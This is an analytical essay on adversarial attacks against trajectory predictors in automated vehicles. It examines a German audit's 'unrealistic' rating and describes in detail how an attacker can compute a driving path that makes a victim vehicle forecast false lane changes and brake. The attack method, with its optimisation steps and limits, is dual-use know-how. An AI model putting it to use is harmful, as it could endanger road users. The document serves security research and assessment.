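# Adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction in automated driving, and the access they require

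## How an automated vehicle predicts other road users, and what "access" means

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. To choose a path, the software must estimate where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. Engineers call this trajectory prediction, or behaviour prediction when the output also names the manoeuvre, such as a lane change. In most recent research, the model that makes the prediction (the predictor) is a neural network. A small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input, called a perturbation, can cause a large error in its output. An adversarial attack is an attempt to exploit this well-documented weakness. An attacker who misleads the predictor of another vehicle (the victim vehicle) might make it brake for a car that is only driving straight on, or fail to brake for one that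 is about to pull across its path.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could mislead a vehicle's predictions from outside the vehicle. A German government audit project rated attacks on behaviour prediction "unrealistic", while security researchers have reported misleading predictors by driving a car in a particular way, by placing objects beside a parked car and by supplying false data. The answer depends largely on what "access" means, because the word covers several different things.

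### One passing car, from sensor to brake

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a joint report of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the usual software design as a pipeline of perception, planning and control. When a car overtakes the victim vehicle on the left, it enters this pipeline as raw sensor data. Cameras capture its colour and outline up to about 100 metres away but measure distance poorly. LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures distance precisely up to about 200 metres, and radar adds relative speed. A detection network then turns each image or cloud of laser points into a list of boxes, each with a position and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian".

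A single list of boxes doesn't show how the overtaking car is moving, so the tracker links detections of the car across frames. It gives the car an identifier that is meant to stay the same from frame to frame, and estimates the car's heading and speed from the linked detections. The record of the car's recent positions, speeds and headings is its state history. The predictor takes this history, the histories of the other road users in view and often a lane map, and returns a sequence of future positions for each road user. If the overtaking car's predicted positions cross the victim vehicle's intended path, the planner lowers the victim vehicle's speed or picks another path. The controller turns the planned path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats at the next time step.

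Errors change as they pass down this chain. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), traced them through 121 papers, most of them on sensor attacks and defences. Trackers often contain a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the object's earlier motion, so a single-frame fault tends to disappear there, but a persistent one gets through. The predictor has the opposite effect because it extends a position error into the future, so a false object at medium distance can lead to a forecast conflict close to the vehicle.

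Carmakers publish little about the software in their vehicles. Dede and colleagues warned that their overview is based mainly on academic work and may not match what cars on the road use.

### The predictor as a function

The notation of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, serves well here, with symbols for the map and the model's parameters added. Let $s_t^i$ be the state of road user $i$ at time step $t$: its position and, depending on the model, its speed or heading. Its state history over the last $L_I$ steps is

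$$H_t^i = (s_{t-L_I+1}^i, \dots, s_t^i).$$

For $N$ road users in view and a map $M$, the predictor is a function $f$ with parameters $\theta$ that returns a predicted path for each of them:

$$(P_t^1, \dots, P_t^N) = f_\theta(H_t^1, \dots, H_t^N, M), \qquad P_t^i = (p_{t+1}^i, \dots, p_{t+L_O}^i).$$

A predictor can work with or without a map. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested predictors on nuScenes, a collection of city driving data with two frames per second. Those predictors used four past frames (roughly two seconds) to forecast the next twelve (six seconds). Some predictors return several candidate paths with a probability for each.

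In the formula, the forecast depends only on the histories, the map, and the function with its parameters, so these are what an attacker could change to alter the forecast.

Researchers score a forecast against the positions that the road user really went on to occupy. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

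$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{L_O}\sum_{k=1}^{L_O} \lVert p_{t+k} - s_{t+k} \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_{t+L_O} - s_{t+L_O} \rVert,$$

where $s$ stands for the position part of the state only. Both measures are blind to direction. A forecast two metres too far left and one two metres too far right get the same score, though only one of them puts the overtaking car in the victim vehicle's lane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore added separate averages for deviation to the left, to the right, ahead and behind. They took half a lane width, 1.85 metres in their data, as the average deviation beyond which the vehicle's driving decision will probably change.

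Some evaluations of predictors that return many candidate paths draw 20 samples and score only the best one, as Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) describe in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. This may be a fair test of whether the model covers the true outcome, but it is nearly useless for assessing security, because the planner may act on one of the other 19 paths.

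### A 30-centimetre error, worked through

The simplest predictor needs no training at all. The constant-velocity model, as Schöller and colleagues define it, takes the last two positions, computes the step between them and repeats that step for as long as the forecast runs. With $x_t$ for the latest position, the forecast $k$ steps ahead is

$$p_{t+k} = x_t + k\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) = (k+1)\,x_t - k\,x_{t-1}.$$

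Suppose positions arrive every 0.5 seconds and the overtaking car drives straight along the middle of its lane, but its latest position is wrong by 0.3 metres sideways. To the model, the car appears to have moved 0.3 metres sideways in half a second, a speed of 0.6 metres per second. Over the next three seconds, that speed adds 1.8 metres to the original 0.3, so the forecast is off by 2.1 metres. The formula gives the same answer, since three seconds is six steps and the latest position has a weight of seven. In a lane 3.7 metres wide, the marking is 1.85 metres from the middle, so the forecast puts the centre of the car in the next lane.

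The FDE in this example is 2.1 metres, and the ADE over the six forecast steps is 1.35 metres. The ADE is still below the half-lane threshold, which applies to the average error. A sideways error of a little over 0.4 metres would reach it.

A position error distorts the forecast most when it changes from one position to the next. If both positions are off by the same 0.3 metres, the step between them is right and the forecast stays 0.3 metres out throughout. If the error vanishes after one frame, the false position becomes the older of the two, and the forecast swings 1.8 metres to the other side before it recovers half a second later. The forecast can also miss when the measurements are correct. If a driver really moves the car over by 0.3 metres and then holds the new line, the forecast at three seconds is still wrong by 1.8 metres, because the model has extended a sideways drift that has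 already ended.

The calculation leaves out the tracker. Schöller and colleagues note that their model is sensitive to measurement noise because it does not filter its input, and a Kalman filter before the model would remove part of the jump.

In a neural network, how much each past position counts depends on the training and the scene, so the latest position has no fixed weight of seven. Some networks still end up close to constant velocity. On two standard sets of pedestrian recordings, Schöller and colleagues found that the constant-velocity model had an average ADE of 0.39 metres, against 0.44 for the best network that gave a single forecast. They also found that removing the older part of the history did not make the networks' forecasts worse. These results are from 2019 and cover only pedestrians, so they are weak evidence about today's predictors for cars.

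Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the vehicle predictor FQA, which relies mainly on a vehicle's last two positions, with Trajectron++, which uses the whole history. Trajectron++ was more accurate on ordinary data, but FQA did better under attack on two of three datasets. Their explanation is that perturbing older positions has little effect on FQA because it hardly uses them, while an attacker can exploit any position in the history given to Trajectron++. Supplying a map lowered the error of Trajectron++ on both perturbed and ordinary histories, since changing a car's positions does not change the map.

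### Where the input comes from

FQA and Trajectron++ both work on positions, and Trajectron++ also uses a map and derived quantities such as speed. Neither takes in images. In internally fed prediction like this, other software supplies a list of tracked objects, a map or messages, and the predictor never handles raw sensor data.

In sensor-fed prediction, the network itself takes in camera, LiDAR or radar data. The pedestrian predictor in *Forecasting Pedestrian Trajectory with Machine-Annotated Training Data* (2019) is an early example. Its input is a stack of optical-flow frames, which record how points in the camera image shift from one moment to the next, and its output is a correction to the constant-velocity forecast. A correction near zero means the person will keep walking as before, and a large one means a change of speed. Dede and colleagues also mention a network that detects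 objects, tracks them and forecasts their motion at once. End-to-end driving models go further and produce steering commands directly from sensor data.

An outsider can influence an internally fed predictor even though the predictor has no camera or antenna and its input is a list in the vehicle's memory. That list usually begins as sensor readings, so when the overtaking car drifts 30 centimetres to the left, a number in the list changes without anyone breaking into the vehicle's systems.

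The distinction still matters to an attacker, because a perturbation aimed at a predictor fed by detection and tracking has to make those stages output a believable position. A network that takes sensor data directly might respond to a pattern in the image that doesn't move any detected object. Not all inputs come from the vehicle's sensors. The map may be a file in the vehicle's storage, and some vehicles receive radio messages from other vehicles or roadside equipment.

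### Inside and outside

The term "internal access" covers model knowledge, query access and write access. An attacker may also have abilities that involve no internal access.

| Means | What the attacker can do | Does it require entry to the victim vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Model knowledge | Read the predictor's structure and parameters; an attack that uses this is white-box | No, if a copy of the same software is available elsewhere |
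| Query access | Submit inputs to the predictor and read its answers without seeing the parameters; an attack that uses only this is black-box | No, if the attacker can run an identical copy |
| Write access | Change data inside the vehicle's computers or networks | Yes, physically or over a network |
| Acting on the road | Drive, walk, place objects or shine light where the sensors will pick it up | No |
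| Sending radio messages | Transmit data that the vehicle's receiver accepts | No |

Security taxonomies divide access differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on predictive models by what the attacker can do and, separately, by what the attacker knows. The capabilities include query access and "testing data control", the power to perturb the inputs of a model already in use. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything including the training data, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing. For vehicles, testing data control is too broad a category to show much about the access an attack requires. It covers both an intruder who overwrites numbers on the vehicle's internal network and another driver who steers 30 centimetres to the left.

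Dede and colleagues distinguish a digital context, in which the attacker has got into the vehicle's systems and alters the values that go into a model, from a physical context, in which the attacker can alter only the surroundings. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an attacker gains write access by exploiting a flaw in the head unit (the dashboard computer for navigation and entertainment) over the internet and moving from there to the vehicle's internal network. The attacker then makes small changes to the perception system's output before the planning software uses it. This requires a serious break-in, and most of the work is unrelated to machine learning.

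Radio messages don't fit neatly into either context. The sender is outside the vehicle and doesn't break into any system, but the message is data that can reach the vehicle's software without passing through a camera or laser scanner.

An attacker uses model knowledge and query access to work out a perturbation, and write access, actions on the road or radio messages to deliver it. An attack can therefore require internal access during preparation but none during delivery. In the 2022 study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, for example, the attacker delivers the perturbation only by driving a car near the victim vehicle. To work out that perturbation, they say, the attacker needs either all the parameters of the vehicle's predictor or at least an interface to query it.

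It is not obvious how an attacker would get query access to a car's predictor. NIST's example of query access is a cloud-hosted model that customers can send inputs to and get predictions from. A predictor inside a vehicle normally offers no such service, so the attacker would need a copy of the software or a similar vehicle from which to read the forecasts. Alternatively, the attacker can attack a surrogate model of their own and hope that the attack also works on the victim's model. Dede and colleagues report that black-box attacks in computer vision usually work this way.

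Even if an experiment assumes that the attacker knows the model, the attack may not require that knowledge. NIST points out that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. Zhang, Luo and colleagues observe, however, that real attackers rarely know a vehicle's exact sensors, algorithms or momentary state, and that black-box versions of published attacks are usually weaker. Each attack has to be tested to find out how much weaker its black-box version is.

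## The German audit study that rated attacks on behaviour prediction unrealistic

The rating comes from AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) ran with the car-parts maker ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT). Authorities approve new vehicles under rules written for conventional software, such as UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, and the partners wanted to fill the gaps in those rules on neural networks. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), they aimed to develop general requirements, test methods and tools for assessing the risks of AI in vehicles. The trade news site B2B Cyber Security reported that over about twelve months they compiled 50 requirements, built an expandable test environment and tried out some of the tests in simulation. BSI released the results on 15 December 2022.

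The rating appears in a conference paper by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues (2023), *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. Three of its eight authors worked at ZF, three at TÜViT and two at BSI.

### Ten uses of AI, and one to audit

The team wanted to try its requirements on a real AI system, so it compared ten uses of AI in driving to find a suitable one. It graded each for safety relevance, complexity (the effort needed to establish the remaining risk), the resources needed to build an example, and how far the results would carry over to other uses. The fifth criterion was "attack applicability", graded as simple, medium, complex or unrealistic, where "complex" means that an attack is hard to carry out.

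Alagarswamy and colleagues name three factors that mattered most for the attack grade: scalability, whether literature or demonstrations of an attack exist, and the access interface, which is the point where an adversary has to be able to reach the system. They don't define scalability, but it presumably means how many vehicles a single attack can affect. They preferred a use of AI with a direct attack interface to the AI component and with attacks that are fairly simple in practice. An easy target suited a trial audit, which can't test resistance to attack if nobody knows how to attack the system.

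| Use of AI | Safety relevance | Complexity | Attack applicability | Result of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | High | Complex | Medium | Dropped: large models, few specific datasets |
| Lane keeping | High | Medium | Simple | Shortlisted |
| Lane changing | High | Complex | Medium | Dropped: large models, few specific datasets |
| Adaptive cruise control | High | Medium | Complex | Dropped: large models, few specific datasets |
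| Global path planning | None | Simple | Unrealistic | Dropped: no safety relevance, attack unrealistic |
| Traffic sign assistant | Low | Simple | Simple | Chosen |
| Driver monitoring | Medium | Medium | Unrealistic | Dropped: attack very challenging or unrealistic |
| Map-based localisation | High | Medium | Complex | Dropped: large models, few specific datasets |
| Road user detection | High | Complex | Medium | Shortlisted |
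| Behaviour prediction | High | Complex | Unrealistic | Dropped: attack very challenging or unrealistic |

The traffic sign assistant, which only displays signs to the driver, was chosen because it was the least complex of the three on the shortlist and the partners had experience with it. Hammerschmidt's *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* already described laboratory attacks on traffic sign recognition when the project began, and BSI had commissioned a study of traffic sign classifiers in 2020.

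The team warned that the grades "must be seen relative to each other". "Unrealistic" therefore places behaviour prediction among the three hardest of the ten targets, and is not an estimate of how likely an attack is. The body of the paper uses softer wording than the table, calling such attacks "very challenging or unrealistic". The paper describes no experiment on a predictor, so the grade does not record a failed attempt. The team dropped behaviour prediction before any testing began, although they had given it the highest grade for safety relevance.

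### What the trial audit tested

In its trial, the team attacked a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-18, which it had trained on 43 classes of German traffic signs. *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a talk for BSI (von Twickel, 2023), put the network's ordinary accuracy at more than 99%. One of the 50 requirements concerns performance under worst-case conditions, for which the team set a pass mark of 90% as an example. The network failed both tests, classifying 2,031 of 2,580 images correctly (79%) with simulated heavy rain and 552 (21%) under an adversarial attack.

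The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of computing perturbations. In its usual form, it starts from an image $x_0$ with the true label $y$ and repeats the step

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k, y)\big).$$

$L$ measures the error in the network's answer, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase that error. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The team set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, that is nearly a third of the full range, and a person would probably notice the change.

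To use PGD, an attacker needs knowledge of the model to compute the gradient, and write access to alter the image pixel by pixel after the camera has recorded it. Alagarswamy and colleagues acknowledge that PGD works in the digital domain and that physical attacks in the surroundings are the larger threat. They still ran PGD against a target they graded "simple", although an outsider could not deliver the attack in that form. The grade must therefore rest on other attacks, such as altered or projected signs. A similar allowance for behaviour prediction would mean considering what an outsider can do on the road as well as what an intruder can do to the predictor's input.

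### The argument from the missing interface

The paper does not explain its grade for behaviour prediction. It cites no source for the grade, does not mention internal access, and does not describe what the assumed attacker knows or whether he is inside the vehicle or on the road. Its criteria do suggest a reason, though. The paper calls attacks on global path planning unrealistic because they would have to target the AI component *directly*, and it introduces its verdict on driver monitoring and behaviour prediction with the word "similarly".

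A stranger on the road has no obvious way to feed false data to any of these systems. A route planner works on a road map and traffic information, a driver-monitoring camera points into the cabin, and an internally fed predictor receives a list of tracked objects. For behaviour prediction, the argument would then run as follows. This is a reconstruction, and the team may have reasoned differently:

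1. The predictor takes in a list of tracked objects that other software in the vehicle supplies.
2. To attack the predictor, an adversary must change that list.
3. Changing the list requires write access.
4. Anyone with write access has already broken into the vehicle, which is difficult, hard to repeat across many vehicles and probably offers easier ways of doing harm.

The argument is sound for an attacker who edits the list itself, as in the break-in through the head unit that Dede and colleagues describe. An attacker with that much access may be able to interfere with braking or steering without manipulating forecasts.

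The first step of the argument fails when the prediction network takes its input from sensors, because the network is then as exposed to the outside world as a traffic sign classifier. When the input is a list produced inside the system, the third step is weak, because the list is built from sensor readings and an outsider can change it by changing those readings.

The overtaking car's 30-centimetre shift could come from an intruder who overwrites its position value, an outsider who misleads the detection network, or the driver's own steering. Each case requires different access and involves an error in a different component.

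This affects how to read the table, because the team graded attacks on "the AI component" of each use. An attack that fools the detection network counts as an attack on road user detection, which has its own row and is graded "medium". On this reading, the grade for behaviour prediction covers only attacks on the predictor itself, and the two grades are consistent. This is the best defence of the rating, but it has two problems.

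The paper states that "for all use cases" it includes the required perception of road users or objects, and does not consider only the final control algorithms. If this applies to behaviour prediction, then that row also covers attacks on detection that corrupt the forecast. However, the sentence comes from a paragraph about functions that steer or brake the vehicle, so it may refer only to those. The grades fit this narrower reading, since collision avoidance and lane changing have the same "medium" grade as road user detection, while behaviour prediction does not.

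Even on the wider reading, "complex" would be a more reasonable grade than "medium", because producing a chosen false forecast is harder than attacking detection alone. Hiding a car from the detection network for a moment may be enough to disturb collision avoidance. But to control the forecast, the attacker has to shift the car's detected position by a consistent amount, over enough frames that the tracker doesn't smooth the error away.

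The second difficulty is more serious. When an attacker drives a car along a carefully chosen path, the detection network reports the car's true position, the tracker links the detections correctly, and the state history is accurate, but the forecast is wrong. This attack therefore cannot be counted in the row for road user detection, and its access interface is the public road.

### What was already in print

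Zhang, Hu and colleagues published an attack of this kind, the driving attack, in 2022, before Alagarswamy and colleagues posted their preprint on 27 February 2023. The preprint does not cite the driving attack or any other work on attacking trajectory prediction. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not say when they settled the grades. The project had been running for most of 2022, so they may have settled them before they knew of the driving attack. The attack with objects placed around a parked car came later and could not have influenced the grade.

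The driving attack gets a mixed result on the team's three factors. It scales badly because each attempt needs a car and driver close to one particular victim vehicle, whereas an altered traffic sign can affect every vehicle that passes. In 2022, there was also little literature on it compared with the literature on traffic signs. On the access interface, the attack does well in delivery but less well in preparation, which requires knowledge of the model or query access to it. The team published no weights for the factors, so readers cannot recompute the grade. Scalability and literature alone make a low rank relative to the other nine uses defensible, but the claim that outsiders have no interface to the predictor is not defensible.

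### How other assessments treat access

Two years earlier, Dede and colleagues had written in their report for ENISA and the Joint Research Centre that attacks on a vehicle's AI "may not necessarily require access to the internal system of the vehicle". Their examples were paint on the road that misguides navigation and stickers that prevent a vehicle from recognising a stop sign. Christian Berghoff of BSI, the second author of the audit paper, was one of the report's reviewers, so at least one member of the audit team knew the general point. However, both examples concern perception, and they do not show whether the point also applies to prediction. The evidence was also limited, since according to the report, work on AI security in automated vehicles as of 2021 consisted of theoretical analysis and experiments in laboratories and controlled environments.

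On its web page *Automated driving as an AI application area*, BSI similarly warns that attackers can affect AI systems indirectly through the vehicle's sensors, for instance by projecting a traffic sign onto a wall. The optical sensors register such a sign as they would a metal one. The page also lists radio connections and storage media in the vehicle as sources of input. The argument from the missing interface does not account for this kind of indirect route.

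*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for how concrete the research on a threat is. The lowest covers theoretical work with no connection to a driving application, and the highest covers vulnerabilities that someone has exploited in practice. The scale measures only evidence and leaves out scalability and access. The 2022 driving attack would fall somewhere in the middle, since the study used vehicle predictors and recorded traffic but did not attack a vehicle in service. A reader can check such a grade against the literature and raise it when a new experiment appears. This avoids part of the problem with "unrealistic", which combines three considerations and so leaves it unclear what finding would change the grade.

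The fourth step of the reconstructed argument, that write access is too hard to get, also depends on who the attacker is. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, counts suppliers under government or military pressure among the top risks for connected and automated vehicles. Such a supplier would not need to break in, because it already has access to the vehicle, known or hidden. It could change how the automated driving system works and send the change to many vehicles at once as a normal update. This attacker could alter the predictor's input, but it could also alter nearly everything else in the vehicle.

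### The follow-up project

The three partners continued with AIMobilityAudit, which they planned to run until September 2024. In June 2023, von Twickel listed its aims: more complex example systems, tests of further requirements and existing defences, industry-grade systems, and a technical guideline for vehicle approval. He also presented the comparison of ten uses again, which still included behaviour prediction, and said that feasibility of testing had mattered most in choosing among them.

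AIMobilityAudit seems to have produced a procedure rather than a new set of grades. The consultancy ADVISORI, in *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, credits the project with a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems. This account is secondhand but matches the title of a document that BSI submitted to the United Nations working party on automated vehicles in January 2025, *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements in Automotive*. The working party's agenda, as given in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, listed the document under "Artificial Intelligence in vehicles" as a BSI technical guideline.

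There is no sign that BSI has revised or defended the rating. The agency's web page on automated driving doesn't mention it. In July 2026 BSI published a draft of A5, a broader AI audit framework for providers, operators and others responsible for AI systems, according to *A5* (2026) by the security consultancy usd. Comments on the draft were open until 31 August 2026.

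## A car driven along a computed path

The driving attack changes nothing in or on the victim vehicle, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the argument from the missing interface. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe it as the first adversarial attack on trajectory prediction for automated vehicles to consider real-world constraints and impacts. In their main example, a car drives beside the victim vehicle and stays in its own lane. The attacker varies the car's position slightly so that the victim's predictor forecasts a lane change that the car never makes, and the victim vehicle brakes to let it in. On a motorway, this braking could cause a rear-end collision.

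### Computing the path

The attacker starts from an ordinary driving path, taken from recorded traffic in the experiments, and searches for the small change that most degrades the forecast. Let $H$ be the state history of the attacker's car and $\Delta$ the perturbation, which shifts each position in that history. Speeds and other quantities derived from the positions change accordingly.

No position may shift by more than 1 metre. A car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre free on each side, so this limit keeps it in its lane. The car's speed, its lengthwise and sideways acceleration, and the rate at which each acceleration changes must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If a quantity is normally distributed, about 99.7% of its values fall within that range. The check includes three recorded positions before the altered stretch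 and three after it, so that the car doesn't jump onto or off its new path.

If a candidate perturbation breaks a limit, the program shrinks the whole of it by the largest factor $\lambda$ that makes the path acceptable:

$$\max \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 \ \text{ and } \ H + \lambda\Delta \in C,$$

where $C$ is the set of histories that respect every limit.

The attacker also has to choose which error to maximise. ADE and FDE will do if any wrong forecast is good enough. To fake a lane change to the left, the attacker maximises the average deviation to the left:

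$$D = \frac{1}{L_O}\sum_{k=1}^{L_O} (p_{t+k} - s_{t+k})^{\mathsf T}\, r_{t+k}.$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is a unit vector pointing to the left of the car's actual direction of travel. The product keeps only the part of the error in that direction. Vectors that point right, forward or backward give the other three objectives, which are used to fake a lane change to the right, an acceleration or a braking manoeuvre.

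An attacker who knows the model can use projected gradient descent, as the German audit team did against its traffic sign classifier, but changing positions instead of pixels. The program starts with a random perturbation. In each of up to 100 rounds, it shrinks the perturbation until the path is within all the limits, runs the predictor, and moves each position slightly in the direction that increases the chosen error. It keeps the perturbation that gave the largest error.

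An attacker with only query access can't compute the gradient, so they use particle swarm optimisation instead. The algorithm submits a group of candidate perturbations to the predictor and scores each by the error it causes. It then moves every candidate towards its own best version so far and the best one in the group. With the study's settings, computing one path takes up to about a thousand queries, so in practice the attacker would need a copy of the predictor.

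### How far the forecasts moved

The team attacked FQA, Trajectron++ and GRIP++, a network that works on positions and headings. They drew 100 scenes at random from each of three datasets: nuScenes, ApolloScape (city recordings) and NGSIM (highway recordings). Only nuScenes has maps, so they ran Trajectron++ on it with and without them, making ten combinations of model and dataset. When Trajectron++ returned several candidate paths, they scored the most probable one.

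The table gives Zhang, Hu and colleagues' published ADE, in metres, before and after the attack that uses knowledge of the model. Each attack here targets a single forecast.

| Predictor | ApolloScape (city) | NGSIM (highway) | nuScenes (city) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
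| Trajectron++ with map | no map | no map | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The reported average increase was 167% for ADE and 150% for FDE, which is the basis for the headline figure of more than 150%. The increases varied widely, from 27% in ADE for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape, where the original error was so small that even a small added error makes a large percentage. When ADE is averaged in metres over the ten combinations, the attack roughly doubled it, from 3.9 to 7.8.

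The other headline figure is that 62.2% of the attacks shifted the forecast by an average of more than 1.85 metres, which is half a lane width. This figure seems to include attacks that push the forecast ahead or behind, for which half a lane width has no special meaning. A fake lane change needs a sideways shift. The mean sideways shift exceeded 1.85 metres in six of the ten combinations, covering all three predictors on ApolloScape and Trajectron++ on the other two datasets. For GRIP++ and FQA on those two datasets, it was between 0.3 and 1.5 metres. These smaller shifts include the results on highway recordings, although sudden braking would be most dangerous on a highway.

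The limits on acceleration also differ widely between datasets, because the team derived them from the data. According to their supplement, the limit on lengthwise acceleration was 1.5 m/s² for NGSIM, 2.6 for nuScenes and 9.9 for ApolloScape. A car brakes at about that last rate in an emergency stop on a dry road, and an ordinary car can't speed up nearly that fast. The team checked the limits by hand and judged them reasonable, but 9.9 m/s² hardly describes normal driving. This high limit may explain part of the large effect on ApolloScape, particularly lengthwise, where the mean shift was 6.31 metres against 2.49 sideways. It can't explain all of it, since the ADE of Trajectron++ also rose by 317% on NGSIM under the tightest limits. The sideways limit on ApolloScape, 1.9 m/s², is much more plausible, so the fake lane changes are less open to this doubt.

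Even within the limits, the computed paths change speed or acceleration unusually often. The team argues that a small share of ordinary drivers do the same, so a reasonable observer or a detector could not always tell the computed paths from real ones. But *SA-Attack* (2024) shows an example in which the team's method produced an uneven path that no car could follow. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) dealt with the problem by building a model of vehicle motion into the attack.

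Shifts much smaller than 1 metre also work. When the team limited the shift to 0.2 metres on ApolloScape, ADE rose by 86%, compared with 239% at 1 metre. The share of attacks that moved the forecast by more than half a lane width fell from 53.6% to 27%.

### Holding the error for several seconds

A predictor issues a new forecast several times a second, and one wrong forecast among many right ones may have little effect on the planner. The team therefore also computed paths that cause errors in several consecutive forecasts. The program maximises the average error over all $L_P$ forecasts and perturbs $L_I + L_P - 1$ positions. On ApolloScape, with two frames per second, a three-second attack covers six forecasts and eleven positions.

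This is harder because the histories overlap. Each position of the car belongs to several successive histories, and the shift that most increases the error in one forecast may reduce it in the next. Over three seconds, ADE rose by 142% instead of 239%. The mean sideways shift fell from 2.49 metres to 0.95, and only 22% of the attacks exceeded half a lane width. The 22% is a better guide than the 62.2% to what might happen on a road, though it comes from one dataset.

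### Attacking without the victim's parameters

Attacks that only queried the model were nearly as effective as those that used knowledge of its internals. On ApolloScape, particle swarm search, which needs only queries, caused errors of about the same size as projected gradient descent, which uses the model's gradients, although the search used somewhat larger perturbations. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of values to search. A history in ApolloScape has six positions with two coordinates each, so an attacker targeting a single forecast has twelve numbers to choose, while an image has thousands of pixels. The search still requires the coordinates of the forecast, and *DTP-Attack* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for depending on gradients or detailed access to the model.

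An attacker who can neither see a predictor's parameters nor query it has to use a surrogate model. To test this, the team computed paths against one predictor and fed them to another. The paths increased the second predictor's error in about 90% of cases, counting any increase, however small. The team also measured the error on the second predictor as a percentage of the error on the first, averaged over the six objectives. Paths computed against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ scored 61% and 65%, respectively, on FQA. On GRIP++, paths computed against the other two predictors scored 43% and 40%, and on Trajectron++ only 17% and 16%.

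These percentages overstate how well the attack transferred, because predictors make errors even without an attack. Judging by the mean errors on ApolloScape, an unattacked predictor would already score between about 6% and 12%. Much of the effect therefore carried over to FQA, but very little to Trajectron++. The team suspects that the attack transferred less well to Trajectron++ because that predictor uses more features of the path. All three predictors were also trained on the same dataset, whereas an outsider's surrogate would probably be trained on different data from a carmaker's predictor. A surrogate may be enough against some vehicles, but the attacker would have little way of knowing which.

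### From a false forecast to a braking car

The team examined three recorded ApolloScape scenes, with GRIP++ as the predictor, to find out whether the errors affect a planner. Each attack lasted three seconds.

In the first scene, the attacker's car drives alongside the victim vehicle. Without an attack, the forecast is off by 0.18 metres sideways. With shifts of at most 0.5 metres, the mean deviation to the left rises to 1.27 metres, and in the first three frames the forecast path crosses the victim's own. The planning code of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would respond by trying to stop before the crossing point. That would take a deceleration of 12 m/s², which is above the maximum configured for normal driving and more than most cars can achieve. The mean deviation is below the team's 1.85-metre threshold, so the threshold is only a rough guide to what makes a planner react.

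In the second scene, the attacker's car does move into the victim's lane, but its computed path makes the predictor expect it to go straight. The victim vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. The team tried smoothing the paths and adding perturbed examples to the training data, but these defences did not prevent the delay.

In the third scene, the attacker's car drives about 10 metres ahead of the victim vehicle at a nearly constant speed. Small variations in its speed make the predictor forecast that it will brake. The forecast's mean deviation to the rear grows from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, one forecast path is half as long as before, and the planner slows the victim vehicle down.

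These scenes are calculations on recordings, in which the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the victim vehicle does. The team also ran Apollo 6.0 in the driving simulator LGSVL. Apollo has its own predictor, which uses two seconds of history at ten frames per second. The simulated vehicle braked for a lane change that did not happen, and the project page, *Prediction-ADV*, describes the braking as hard. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to research predictors, but it doesn't show how often the attack works, because the team reports neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The team also doesn't say whether Apollo had to detect the car from simulated sensor data or received its position directly.

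Nobody drove a car in this study. All the error figures come from recorded traffic that the team altered in a computer.

### What the attacker needs on the road

The attacker needs no write access. The other requirements are considerable, and the experiments covered them unevenly.

| The attacker needs | How the study dealt with it |
|---|---|
| The predictor's parameters, or an interface that returns its forecasts | The team had the predictors and assumed that the attacker would too |
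| The recent paths of all road users nearby | The team took them from the recordings |
| A forecast of those road users while the attack lasts | The team tested this on 75 scenes |
| A car that follows the computed path exactly | The team assumed this and suggested that software could steer |
| A position close to the victim vehicle at the right moment | The team chose suitable scenes |

Forecasting the surrounding traffic was the easiest of these. The attacker has to predict where the other road users will be before computing a path. In the test, the attacker knew the first three seconds of an ApolloScape scene, used GRIP++ to forecast everyone else's movements for the next three, and computed a path from that forecast. The errors the attack caused were 95% as large as with perfect knowledge. In a separate test, the attack worked about as well with half or all of the other road users deleted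 from the scenes. The forecast for the attacker's car evidently depends mostly on that car's own history.

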